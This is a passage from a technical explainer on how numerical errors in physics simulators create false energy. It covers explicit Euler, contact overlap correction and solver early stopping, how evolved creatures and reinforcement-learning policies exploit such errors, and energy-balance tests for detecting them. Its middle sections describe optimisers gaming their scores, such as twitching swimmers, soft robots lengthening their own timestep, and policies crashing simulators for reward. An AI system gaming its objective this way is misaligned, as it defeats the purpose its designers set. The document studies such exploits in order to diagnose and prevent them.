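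Substeps, like any shorter timestep, can worsen launches from existing overlaps, so Macklin and colleagues cap the separating speed. An older PhysX manual, quoted by AndrePatri in *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, listed less energy from overlap correction as an advantage of TGS, "depending on solver convergence". The current manual no longer lists this advantage. A bug report for the Unity game engine, *Rigidbody collisions are erratic when using the Temporal Gauss Seidel Physics solver*, describes cubes that fly explosively off a plane with TGS. Unity marked it "Won't Fix". The report doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that launches can still happen with TGS.

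### Solvers that run to a tolerance

Another approach is to solve for all contacts together. For the two blocks, the equations are λ₁ − λ₂ = 0.1 and −λ₁ + 1.1λ₂ = 0, where λ₁ is the impulse at the floor and λ₂ is the impulse between the blocks. The solution is λ₁ = 1.1 N s and λ₂ = 1.0 N s. Solving the equations directly takes no longer when the mass ratio is higher. In a real scene, the program must also determine which contacts push and which slide. *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* (Macklin, Erleben and colleagues, 2019) notes that direct methods can be more accurate than PGS but are typically hard to run in parallel and scale poorly to large problems.

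MuJoCo and Drake simplify the contact problem to make it convex, so any minimum the solver finds is global. They use Newton's method, which accounts for the coupling between all contacts at every iteration. It can stop when the remaining error is below a tolerance instead of after a fixed number of iterations. Kurtz and Castro use a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ with fixed timesteps. When their integrator adjusts its own timestep, the solver only has to be accurate enough for the error the user requested, and it can skip the iterations if its first guess is good enough.

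A tolerance protects the simulation only if the solver has enough iterations to reach it. MuJoCo also limits the number of iterations, and MuJoCo Playground sets that limit between one and four, so even Newton's method may stop before reaching the tolerance.

Even a fully converged solution can be wrong if the solver's simplified problem is inaccurate. In the convex version of the contact problem, a sliding contact hovers above the surface at a height of hμv, where h is the timestep, μ is the friction coefficient and v is the sliding speed. A foot sliding at 1 m/s with μ = 0.5 and a 5 ms timestep floats 2.5 mm above the ground. These solvers can also have trouble converging. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) cites earlier work showing that large mass ratios can slow methods that search for forces, and large stiffness ratios can slow methods that search for velocities.

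### Tests with cubes and legged robots

In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec and colleagues tested the solvers separately from the engines. They implemented the solvers in one framework with a 1 ms timestep and ran each until its error fell below 10⁻⁶ or it reached 10,000 iterations.

In one test, a 1,000 kg cube rested on a 1 g cube. PGS and RaiSim's solver, which also handles one contact at a time, reached the iteration limit without converging, and the cubes moved unrealistically. The two-block formula predicts this, since at a mass ratio of a million, 10,000 sweeps would still leave 99% of the error. Newton's method and two other methods that treat the contacts together worked well. The one-at-a-time solvers became more accurate as the two masses became more similar.

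Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated Solo, a small four-legged robot, using the same walking controller with different solvers. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of solver hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and bumps of about 10 cm, PGS occasionally reached the 10,000-iteration limit. The robot's speed also varied between solvers there, but much of that variation came from differences in contact models, not early stopping. The study measured violations of the contact laws rather than energy, so it shows that PGS can fail to converge during ordinary walking, but not that the robot gained energy.

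*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three physics engines against 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Drake and MuJoCo solved their contact equations accurately at each step, while Bullet's PGS solver could stop at its iteration limit before converging. The researchers fitted friction, stiffness and damping separately for each engine.

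| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° |

Bullet did almost as well as Drake and better than MuJoCo, whose softer contacts lasted too long. For a single light object, the contact model evidently mattered more than whether the solver was allowed to stop early. The test was also easy for PGS because it had one moving body, no chain, no high mass ratio and a timestep of only 0.68 ms. Acosta and colleagues left Bullet out of their harder test, in which Cassie landed from a jump, because Bullet couldn't model the inertia of the motors and gearboxes.

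### When an unfinished solve loses energy

Stopping early doesn't create kinetic energy by itself. When PGS processes a joint or a frictionless contact, it reduces the relative velocity there, as an inelastic collision would, which can only remove kinetic energy. In the two-block example, four sweeps reduce the kinetic energy from 0.055 to 0.026 J, and a complete solve would remove the rest. The solver can add energy only if it also reuses old impulses, corrects overlap or applies a bounce. Without these, the blocks sink into the floor and lose potential energy.

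The energy loss is easy to see in soft bodies. Macklin and colleagues simulated hanging cloth with 40 iterations and then with 40 substeps, and the cloth stretched more and lost energy faster with iterations. They attribute the faster loss to the longer timestep of their implicit method, so early stopping was not the only cause. *An Efficient Multilevel Preconditioned Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Method for Incremental Potential Contact* (2026) compares two versions of a solver given the same computing time. The version that converged well produced smooth, plausible motion, while the other produced excessive damping and severe distortion.

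A simulation can both lose and gain energy in a single episode. The 100 kg block and the 1 kg block beneath it lose about 120 J of potential energy as they sink 12 cm into the floor. When the heavy block is gone, the correction gives the light block 3 J in one timestep. An energy balance over the whole episode would show a large loss, but a policy rewarded for the light block's height would still benefit from the 3 J.

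## How do evolved creatures and trained policies learn to trigger these errors?

An optimiser tries many bodies or movements, scores each one in the simulator and favours those that score well. If a numerical error raises the score, the behaviour that triggers it becomes more common, so an optimiser can exploit the error without any information about the integrator or solver. The clearest documented cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best-scoring designs with random changes to produce the next generation.

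### Swimmers that twitched

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. A network of simple calculations turned each creature's sensor readings into joint torques, and the body and the network evolved together. In a typical population of 300 creatures, the best fifth survived each generation, and higher scorers had more offspring. To evolve swimmers, Sims turned off gravity, added water drag and scored the creatures on speed.

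*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors in faster motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures selected for jumping evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

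Lehman and colleagues don't give the timestep or say which version of Euler's rule Sims used, but explicit Euler would explain why the parts were small and quick. When a force F acts on a mass m for one step, that rule moves the mass by hv, using the old velocity, and raises the velocity by hF/m. The kinetic energy changes by

hFv + h²F²/2m

The first term is the real work done by the force, which is the force times the distance moved. The second term is false energy. With F = mg, it equals the ½mg²h² that made Lynch's ball bounce higher. Because the force is squared, a pull adds as much false energy as a push, so rapid reversals don't cancel the gain. Lighter parts gain more from the same force. With a 10 ms timestep, a 5 N force adds 1.25 J per second to a 100 g part but only 0.125 J per second to a 1 kg part.

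In Sims's published design, the strength of each muscle depended on the maximum cross-section of the two parts it joined, so a muscle could apply a strong force to a small part attached to a large one.

In a 1994 paper on the creatures, Sims describes a more careful simulator that used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, a fourth-order integrator that makes one extra evaluation to estimate its error and adjusts the step accordingly. The simulator usually took one to five steps per 1/30-second frame, and it shortened any step that would have left a new overlap deeper than a set tolerance. Sims warns that evolving creatures will inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding, though the paper doesn't include the story of the twitching swimmers. He calls letting creatures find these leaks a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

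The Euler story appeared in print 24 years after the paper. Sims co-authored the 2018 collection, so the account is first-hand, but it includes no energy measurements. The web page for Sims's video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), mentions outtakes with unexpected methods of cheating but does not describe the methods.

### Soft robots that lengthened their own timestep

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cells of several materials. To save computation, their simulator set its timestep according to the number of cells. Bodies with more cells got a shorter timestep because they were assumed to be less stable.

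Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells. The timestep became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between two steps before the simulator detected a collision. The engine then pushed them out with an upward force. Real ground would have resisted the cells as they sank, taking energy from them. The simulated ground offered no resistance before the collision was detected, so the upward push gave the robots extra energy. They vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

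The rule for choosing the timestep didn't account for the stiffness of the ground, which stays the same even if having fewer cells may make a body's internal springs easier to simulate. The error from a stiff contact can grow sharply with the timestep. In the section on contacts, a 1 kg ball on a floor spring gained at most about 13% of its energy per bounce with a 10 ms timestep. With a timestep of about 32 ms, a ball that is just touching the floor at the start of a step leaves with sixteen times its original energy.

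The researchers made three changes to stop the vibration:

- They increased damping at contacts with the ground, which removes energy from each bounce.
- They raised the minimum size of a creature, so evolution could no longer reach the longest timesteps.
- They adjusted the timestep calculation to reduce how far cells sank into the ground.

This is the best-documented case because the account traces the false energy from the cell count to the timestep, then to the undetected overlap and the push. It doesn't report how much each of the three changes helped or explain how an upward push became forward motion, although an uneven body could move forward by tilting as it bounces.

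### Creatures that exploded

Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, repeated Sims's experiment on ordinary PCs. They used MathEngine, a commercial physics engine whose constraint solver used Baumgarte stabilisation, and drove the joints with PD controllers. The timestep was generally 50 ms, ten times the 5 ms common in legged-robot training.

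That timestep is very long for a motor that acts like a spring. With semi-implicit Euler and torques computed at the start of the step, it makes a critically damped joint unstable if the joint's natural frequency is above 2.6 Hz. Taylor and Massey don't say how MathEngine handled these torques or what gains they used, so this limit only roughly indicates how little margin they had.

Despite attempts to limit the forces on the joints, creatures sometimes evolved movements with forces and speeds that the engine could not handle at its timestep. Errors accumulated until the constraint solver failed to converge. The integrator then produced incorrect velocities, and the body parts flew apart in random directions.

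MathEngine issued warnings when this was about to happen. Taylor and Massey counted the warnings for each creature and ended the simulation of any creature whose count exceeded a threshold. Throughout each evaluation, they also checked for signs that a creature had already exploded, such as very high velocities, and immediately stopped any that had.

These checks kept exploded creatures from winning, so the case shows that evolved creatures reached the unstable region, but not that they benefited from it. Creatures that triggered slightly fewer warnings than the threshold could also still pass. Taylor and Massey worked for MathEngine's maker at the time, so they had little reason to exaggerate the engine's faults. They found weaknesses in other engines too, and concluded that evolutionary algorithms will almost inevitably run into them.

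### Winning without a numerical error

Some of Sims's other creatures succeeded without breaking any physical law. When Sims scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some also somersaulted to travel further. Their energy came from their starting height. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse, with no friction or muscle forces, until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and starting the scoring only after that.

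Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case from Peter Krcah, who scored jumping creatures on how high the block that started lowest rose. Some evolved into a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air. Their scores were almost ten times those of creatures that really jumped. Taylor and Massey's creatures sometimes started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without their really travelling.

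A more accurate integrator would not have prevented any of this, because the fault was in the scoring. Twitching limbs alone don't prove a numerical error either. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a policy trained to steer a robotic fish in a simple model of water. In that model, a large, slow stroke is equivalent to a small, fast flutter, and an unrestricted policy settles on the flutter. The flutter looks much like the behaviour of Sims's swimmers, but it comes from the model of the water, so a shorter timestep would not remove it.

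### Choosing the moment of contact

A controller can also accumulate errors that are too small to notice individually. With random timing, the 1 kg ball simulated at a 10 ms timestep gains 0.5% more energy per bounce on average, or about 5% over ten bounces. A controller that always picks the best moment gains 13% per bounce. After ten bounces, the ball has 3.4 times its original energy and rises 17 cm instead of 5 cm.

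Very small movements are enough to control when a foot lands within a timestep. At 1 m/s, extending a leg by 1 cm shifts the contact by 10 ms, an entire timestep. If a gait repeats after a whole number of control steps, the foot lands at the same point within a timestep on every stride. In some gaits, that point will be favourable by chance, and they will score slightly higher than otherwise equal gaits. Training can then gradually shift the policy towards them, without the policy having to calculate the timing.

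This arithmetic describes an ideal ball, not a trained robot. If a damped contact removes more than 13% of the energy, good timing can only reduce the loss. Random variation in the ground or the sensors also makes it harder to time the contact well.

### How training amplifies a rare launch

A sudden launch affects learning differently from a slow gain because one episode may score far above the others. Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The result, called the standardised advantage, determines how much an update raises or lowers the probability of the actions that led to that score. Algorithms usually compute it for each action, but whole episodes are enough to show the effect.

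Suppose 1% of episodes contain a launch and score 1,000, while the rest score 10. The average is 19.9 and the standard deviation is 98.5. A launch gets an advantage of (1,000 − 19.9)/98.5, or +9.95, and an ordinary episode gets −0.10. Each launch therefore influences the update 99 times as strongly as an ordinary episode.

If there are only two possible scores and a fraction p of episodes contain a launch, the normalized advantage of a launch is √((1 − p)/p), which depends only on how rare launches are. If 1% of episodes contain a launch, each launch gets an advantage of +9.95, even if it scores a million.

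| Episodes with a launch | Advantage of a launch | Advantage of an ordinary episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +31.6 | −0.03 |
| 1% | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 10% | +3.0 | −0.33 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.0 |

Launches also hide real progress. Suppose ordinary episodes score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Without launches, an episode that scores 15 because the robot walks well gets an advantage of +1. If 1% of episodes are launches that score 1,000, the same episode is below average and gets an advantage of −0.05, so the update makes good walking slightly less likely.

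Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm widely used for legged robots, slows this process. With its usual setting, making a successful action more than 20% more likely in one update doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. If the share of launches also grew by 20% per update, it would rise from 1% to half of all episodes in 22 updates, a small part of a typical training run. Launches that require several actions in a row can become common faster, because an update can make each of those actions more likely.

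Evolution can spread a trick even more quickly. With Sims's settings, 60 creatures survive each generation and produce 240 offspring in proportion to their scores. If one survivor scores ten times as much as each of the others, it has about 35 of the offspring. If 20 of those inherit the trick and survive along with their parent, 21 of the next 60 survivors have it, and they produce 84% of the following offspring if they keep the same tenfold advantage.

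Modern training runs are long enough to encounter rare errors many times. An error that launches the robot once in a million control steps would occur about 2,000 times in the legged-robot run of 1.966 billion samples described earlier. But the policy can learn to repeat the launch only if its own actions make it more likely. If 1% of random starting poses put a foot underground and throw the robot upward whatever the policy does, the resulting high scores mostly add noise to the updates.

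### Noise and torque reversals

The first launches usually require unusual movements, which are common early in training because the policy explores by adding random variations to its actions. For example, the forearm from the section on motors has a stiffness of 100 N m/rad and an inertia of 0.01 kg m². A random change of 0.2 rad in its target adds 20 N m of torque, which changes the joint's speed by 10 rad/s in one 5 ms timestep. At the next control step, the noise may push the joint just as hard the other way.

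NVIDIA warns that the high joint speeds and accelerations of early training can make a simulation unstable, so it recommends limiting joint speeds. The random variations usually shrink as training goes on, but by then the policy may have learned to produce a launch reliably.

Rapid torque reversals keep joints in this risky range after the noise has gone. The reversals can also drive light limbs to high speeds, at which the contact, joint-limit and gyroscopic errors described earlier grow. The reversals don't add energy the way they could for Sims's swimmers, because most engines use semi-implicit Euler, which reverses the sign of the h²F²/2m term.

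### When a reset fails to deter

If a simulation diverges, the training program can end the episode and reset the robot, so the policy loses the rewards it would have earned later. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss as the only punishment when a simulated racing car hits the edge of the track. Its algorithm multiplies a reward by γ = 0.99 for every step of delay, so all future rewards together are worth about 1/(1 − γ), or 100, times the reward for one step.

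By the same arithmetic, a policy that earns 1 point per ordinary step loses about 100 points of future reward when a crash triggers a reset. That loss isn't enough to deter a launch that earns 1,000 points before the simulation fails. If penalties for effort and slipping bring the reward for an ordinary step down to −0.5, continuing is worth about −50 points and ending the episode is worth zero, so the policy benefits from crashing the simulator even without a launch.

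Some programs treat certain resets like a time limit and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. If they do this after divergence, the policy loses no reward by being reset. A fixed penalty works only if it is larger than the extra reward from the launch, and neither a reset nor a penalty helps if the program doesn't recognise the launch as a fault.

An invalid calculation can produce a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt used evolution in 1997 to design a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some solutions created forces too large for the computer to store, and the numbers rolled over to zero. The simulator sometimes recorded no force on the aircraft or pilot and gave the solution a perfect score for low stress.

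Rules for ending episodes also affect which physically valid movements a policy discovers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, includes an experiment by Batra and colleagues with a simulated humanoid. The standard task ends when the robot's torso drops too low. Without that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. A minimum height prevents this, but it doesn't stop a robot from launching itself upward.

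### Reinforcement learning cases

The evidence is much weaker for reinforcement learning than for evolution. Reports from 2025 and 2026 often describe policies exploiting their simulators, but they rarely trace the benefit to a timestep, integrator or solver. *The Open Ant* (2026), for example, attributes the exploitation to imperfect dynamics or contact models without naming a numerical cause.

The racing study by Sivashangaran and colleagues comes closest. Policies trained to race in simulation tend to switch the steering from full left to full right and back, which makes a real car weave. The researchers trained their policy in Bullet and attribute the switching to discrete-time simulation, which lets the steering jump between its limits in a single step without penalty. When they subtracted 2 points from the reward for each such jump, the real car stopped weaving and performance in simulation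 did not change.

Sivashangaran and colleagues see the unchanged performance as proof that the reversals exploited a loophole, but it also suggests that the reversals didn't make the simulated car faster. The researchers point to effects the simulator models poorly, including steering motor delay and tyre resistance. A shorter timestep would not add them. The case shows a policy using an unrealistic freedom in the simulator, but it doesn't show one gaining energy from a numerical error.

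In the PyBullet forum thread *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, a user reported that a four-legged robot trained to jump had learned to fly, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity. Erwin Coumans, Bullet's developer, replied that such problems can have various causes, including joints hitting their limits and excessive forces or torques. Nobody in the thread showed that changing the timestep or solver stopped the flight.

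The other post, *Applying torque control makes object fly away from the secene* (m_kramar, 2020), does test the timestep. With a timestep of 1/300 second, applying a torque to one joint of a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot, made the robot fly away. Either a shorter timestep or a different torque fixed the problem. A policy that controls torques could presumably discover by trial and error which ones make the robot fly away, but m_kramar didn't train one.

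Numerical faults can also hinder learning. In *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, an NVIDIA forum user describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that jumped and slid on flat ground with no policy controlling it. The problem eased after the user turned off GPU dynamics and switched to the PGS solver, but the cause is unclear because both settings changed at once. The user was also training a policy with a reward that encouraged standing still, but that robot slid too.

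*A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control Through FABRIK* (2026) reports a clearer numerical fault. In MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, tight limits on cable length made the joint velocities of a simulated arm jitter rapidly. The researchers adjusted the solver's iterations and tolerances, and eventually used ordinary MuJoCo to generate the arm's targets and removed joint velocities from the inputs of the network that estimates future reward. The jitter interfered with training and gave the policy no advantage.

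The best-traced launch in a robot-learning benchmark is the can that flew out of a basket in the study by Zhou and colleagues. PhysX reported an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and a basket wall it wasn't touching, and the solver removed the overlap in one step. Such launches usually harmed the policy. Across five tasks of placing objects in containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an unexplained jump in speed. So did 19 of its successes, and in some of those the can had landed back in the basket. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so the policy hadn't learned to cause the launches. A reward for successful placement would, if anything, train a policy to avoid them.

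The best-known case of trained agents exploiting a physics engine also lacks a numerical diagnosis. Dharna and colleagues describe teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that made the ramps pass through the wall, so the seekers could not use them. The agents' developers attributed this to the engine's contact physics, but did not say whether a shorter timestep or more solver iterations would have stopped it. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, but that exploit came from the game's design, which let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

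*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives stronger support for the general argument about selection, although its simulators are neural networks trained on recordings of a robot. None of the 10,000 recorded rows used for training contained a fall, so at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in one. When the same policies ran in a physics engine, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. The policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a successful policy's. Training had led them to situations where the simulator was wrong in their favour, but the errors came from missing data, not from integration or contact solving.

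The two fields may differ partly because their optimisers can change different things. Sims's swimmers needed small body parts to trigger the errors, and the soft robots needed few cells. A reinforcement learning policy normally works with a body and a timestep that people have chosen, so it has fewer ways to trigger the same errors.

A lack of reports is also weak evidence that such exploits don't occur. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually treat the exploits as obstacles, fix the bug and pass the story on by word of mouth. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), for instance, includes two penalties in a humanoid's reward to discourage it from exploiting the simulator's physics.

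## How can you tell that a simulation is gaining energy?

An energy injection is much easier to find in the positions, velocities and forces at every timestep than in video, where a launch can happen between two frames and a slow gain can look like an energetic gait. It is best to start with the motors off, when only an error can add energy, and then turn the motors and the policy back on.

### With the motors off

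The simplest test is to simulate the robot floating without gravity, contacts, joint limits, motors or damping, starting with random joint velocities. Its kinetic energy, plus any energy in joint springs, should stay constant, so any change comes from the integrator. A position servo with a command of zero still drives its joint toward position zero, so its stiffness and damping must also be set to zero.

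The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation describes an option that computes kinetic and potential energy at every step. With contacts, motors and dissipative forces off, any fluctuation in the total is an integration error, but not necessarily a gain. Semi-implicit Euler makes a spring's energy vary by up to 5% when hω, the time step times the spring's angular frequency, is 0.1, yet it adds no energy over time. It is therefore more useful to compare averages over long periods, such as the first and last ten seconds.

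The next test restores gravity, the ground and damping, keeps the motors off, and drops the robot from a small height. Collisions, friction and damping should only remove energy, so the total must never exceed its value at release. The total can still rise from one timestep to the next without an error, because a soft contact stores energy as the feet press into it and returns part of it as they rebound. If the engine doesn't count this stored energy, the total dips and then partly recovers.

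Suppose the 12 kg robot falls 0.5 m, converting 59 J of potential energy to kinetic energy. With a 5 ms timestep, semi-implicit Euler loses 0.014 J per timestep of free fall, or 0.9 J before the feet land. A false gain of 0.5 J on landing would still leave the total energy below its starting value, so only a plot of energy against time would reveal the gain.

The timing of a rise also helps narrow down the cause. If the energy rises in flight, the integrator or the gyroscopic torque is probably at fault. A rise on landing suggests restitution or overlap correction, and a robot that keeps twitching on the ground may have conflicting constraints. The test is quick, so it is worth repeating after every engine upgrade. A MuJoCo upgrade, for example, introduced the faulty midpoint rule for free bodies.

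### With the motors on

Motors can legitimately add energy, so the test now compares the rise in energy with the work they did. For one joint and one timestep, that work is

W = hτ(v + v′)/2

where τ is the torque during the timestep, and v and v′ are the joint's velocities at its start and end. Adding up the joints gives the motors' total work for the energy balance.

The calculated work of a motor depends on which velocity is multiplied by its torque. Suppose a motor applies 20 N m for 5 ms to the forearm from the section on stiff motors, which has an inertia of 0.01 kg m² and starts at rest. The forearm ends at 10 rad/s with 0.5 J of kinetic energy. Using the average velocity gives exactly 0.5 J of work. Using the starting velocity gives zero work, so the energy balance would show a false gain of 0.5 J. Using the final velocity gives 1 J of work, so the balance would show a false loss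 of 0.5 J.

These errors add up. If the motor reverses in the next timestep and stops the forearm, using the starting velocity adds another 0.5 J of apparent gain. A motor that reversed at every timestep would seem to create 100 J per second.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael used the energy balance to estimate damping from the recorded motion of a version of Acrobot with damping and random motor torques. They tested 15 combinations of damping and timestep. When they averaged the power at the start and end of each step, they recovered the damping in 14 cases, with an error of at most 0.33%. When they used just the power at the start of each step, only two cases gave a clear answer, and the damping was wrong by up to 96%.

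Other mistakes in the log can also look like energy injections or hide them:

- **Sampling too rarely.** If a torque reverses every 5 ms, a log that records it once per 20 ms control step catches the same sign every time. The log has to run at every timestep.
- **Recording the command instead of the torque.** If the policy asks for 30 N m and the motor's limit is 20 N m, the command overstates the work by half and can hide a real gain.
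- **Forgetting outside forces.** Dragging a body with the mouse in MuJoCo's viewer applies a force that does work.
- **Mixing two moments.** MuJoCo computes the energy before it moves the bodies, so after a step the stored energy belongs to the old state and the stored velocities to the new one. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found a similar mismatch in Reacher, a benchmark with a two-jointed arm, whose observations combined new joint angles with an outdated fingertip position. There the error was only about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

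Contact losses are hard to log, but the test can work without them. Friction, damping and impacts with fixed ground should only remove energy, so the robot's energy must never rise by more than the motors and outside forces supplied. But real losses can hide a false gain. A stiff PD controller can also hide a false gain, unless the energy balance treats it as a spring and damper, as in the forearm example.

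Computing a separate energy balance for each loose object makes small launches easier to see. The can that flew out of the basket gained 2.4 J, about 12,000 times its kinetic energy one timestep earlier. That gain might go unnoticed in the total energy of a moving robot.

### At half the timestep

The next test is to replay the same actions with half the timestep but the same control step. For example, a 20 ms control step would then cover eight timesteps of 2.5 ms instead of four of 5 ms. If the robot has PD controllers, the replay should use the recorded target positions and let the simulator recompute the torques. Replaying the recorded torques would remove the feedback, and a walking robot would soon fall.

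The size of the change is a clue to the source of the energy. The following effects come from the formulas and examples in earlier sections:

| Source of false energy | Effect of halving the timestep |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler on a spring | gain per second roughly halves |
| Heun's method on a spring | gain per second falls to about an eighth |
| Contact spring that acts only at whole steps | largest gain per bounce falls to about a quarter |
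| Motor damping computed from the start of the step | growth stops once the timestep is below the stability limit |
| Overlap correction added to an elastic bounce | no change |
| Restitution at a contact with friction | no change |
| Damping curve with the wrong sign | almost no change |
| Overlap that exists at reset | launch energy grows about fourfold, unless the engine caps the speed |

When the timestep is cut to a quarter, the RK4 formula for a spring predicts that drift per second will fall by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. The 850-fold reduction that Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured in Acrobot, which uses RK4, is close to that, as one would expect of an integrator error. A gain that stays the same at a smaller timestep may be physically correct, as when a tall robot falls over, and the energy balance can show whether it is.

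In many robot simulations, small differences grow exponentially, so two accurate runs can end in completely different places after a long replay. Contacts make this worse, since a foot that lands at slightly different times in the two runs may grip in one and slip in the other.

Rounding error can look like a change in physics if you compare two simulations only at the end of a run. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael saw this when they compared software releases on InvertedDoublePendulum, a chaotic balancing task. After one step from the same state, the results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps, and by the end of the run it would have looked like the largest change in physics in their study. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 caused by a new timestep would reach 1 after 128 steps.

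In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov first ran each engine with a timestep of 1/64 ms to produce a reference run. They then restarted the engine from points along that run with longer timesteps and measured how far the bodies strayed over short stretches. Short stretches are useful because, as they point out, once a simulation has left the reference path, further separation may be physically correct. An error-controlled integrator, such as Kurtz and Castro's, could supply the reference run instead.

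For whole episodes, comparing averages is fairer than comparing paths. If a robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s between episodes, the difference between two averages of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.03 m/s. A drop from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s at the shorter timestep would therefore be a real effect. It would show that the gait depends on the timestep, but the cause could be a change in how a servo responds rather than false energy. Comparing the energy balances of the two runs would help to identify the cause.

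### Replaying a single launch

A launch may not recur if the run differs slightly, so investigating one requires an exact replay. Zhou and colleagues rebuild the scene from its random seed and apply the recorded motor commands from the first timestep, which reproduces the episode bit for bit. In PhysX, restoring a saved state partway through isn't enough, because the restored run drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres once bodies touch.

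The researchers then change one setting 0.1 seconds before the launch. They did this for 21 failed attempts to place the can in the basket:

| Change | Median peak speed of the can | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|
| Separating speed capped at 1 m/s | 1.39 m/s | 18 of 21 |
| Can ten times heavier | 3.72 m/s | 14 of 21 |
| More solver iterations | 11.20 m/s | 12 of 21 |

The success counts alone would have been weak evidence. With extra iterations, more than half of the failed episodes succeeded even though the can still reached very high speeds, perhaps because any change gives the can another chance to land in the basket. The speeds are better evidence, and they suggest that the cause was overlap correction rather than a solver that stopped too early.

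This still didn't explain the overlap. In the cases the researchers traced, the two shapes reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart. They ran PhysX's distance calculation on the recorded positions, outside the simulator, and it reproduced all 20 false contacts they tested. The calculation treated triangles below a fixed size threshold as having no area, which caused errors with small pieces of the basket's thin wall. With the smaller threshold from a later PhysX version, all 20 false contacts disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth.

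### Warning signs during training

Full logs take a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues' monitor adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of processing to every 4 ms timestep, which would be impractical for billions of timesteps. Signals that need less computing can identify the episodes worth replaying.

**Overlap depth** is most useful right after a reset. In LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms that runs on MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states had objects inside the floor or table, by up to 38 mm. The engine pushed these objects out at up to 1.83 m/s, but they came to rest before the policy acted, so the scores hardly changed.

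A sudden jump in speed is the clearest sign of a launch. Zhou and colleagues' detector flags objects that have just touched something, are moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms timestep (about nine times the acceleration of gravity).

People need to check the clips that such thresholds flag. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips of the can task physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks only 26% and 30% of the checked flags were real. Shallow contacts caused many of the false alarms. On one of those benchmarks, only 8 of the 62 flags with less than 3 mm of overlap were real, compared with 24 of the 38 with deeper overlap.

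**Contact-force spikes** are harder to interpret because a hard landing produces one even in a correct simulation. If the 12 kg robot lands at 1 m/s and stops within one timestep, the average force is about 2,400 N with a 5 ms timestep and 4,800 N with a 2.5 ms timestep. The impulse is 12 N s in both cases, so it is the better quantity to log.

MuJoCo also reports how many iterations its solver used. A count that repeatedly reaches the limit suggests that the solver is stopping too early. The engine can check this by working backwards from the computed accelerations to the forces that would have caused them. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this reverse calculation is exact, so any mismatch with the forward calculation comes from poor convergence. In engines without this check, one can look for bodies still approaching each other at a contact after the solve.

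Engine warnings are easy to miss. MuJoCo prints each type of warning only the first time it occurs and counts the rest in a table. It clears that table at every reset, so a training program has to save the counts before it resets a robot.

Averaging the return, which is the total reward per episode, can also hide a launch. If one of 4,096 robots scores 1,000 while the others score 10, the average rises by only 0.24. The highest return in each batch is a better warning sign, and the episode that produced it is the first one to replay.

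| Sign | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Energy climbs in free motion | Integrator or gyroscopic error | Turn off motors and contacts, then measure the drift at half the timestep |
| A joint reverses at every timestep | Motor gains too high for the timestep | Lower the damping alone, then halve the timestep alone |
| Robot jumps once after a reset | Feet or links start inside something | Log overlap before the first step, or start the robot slightly higher |
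| Object shoots away from a contact | Overlap correction | Replay exactly with a cap on the separating speed |
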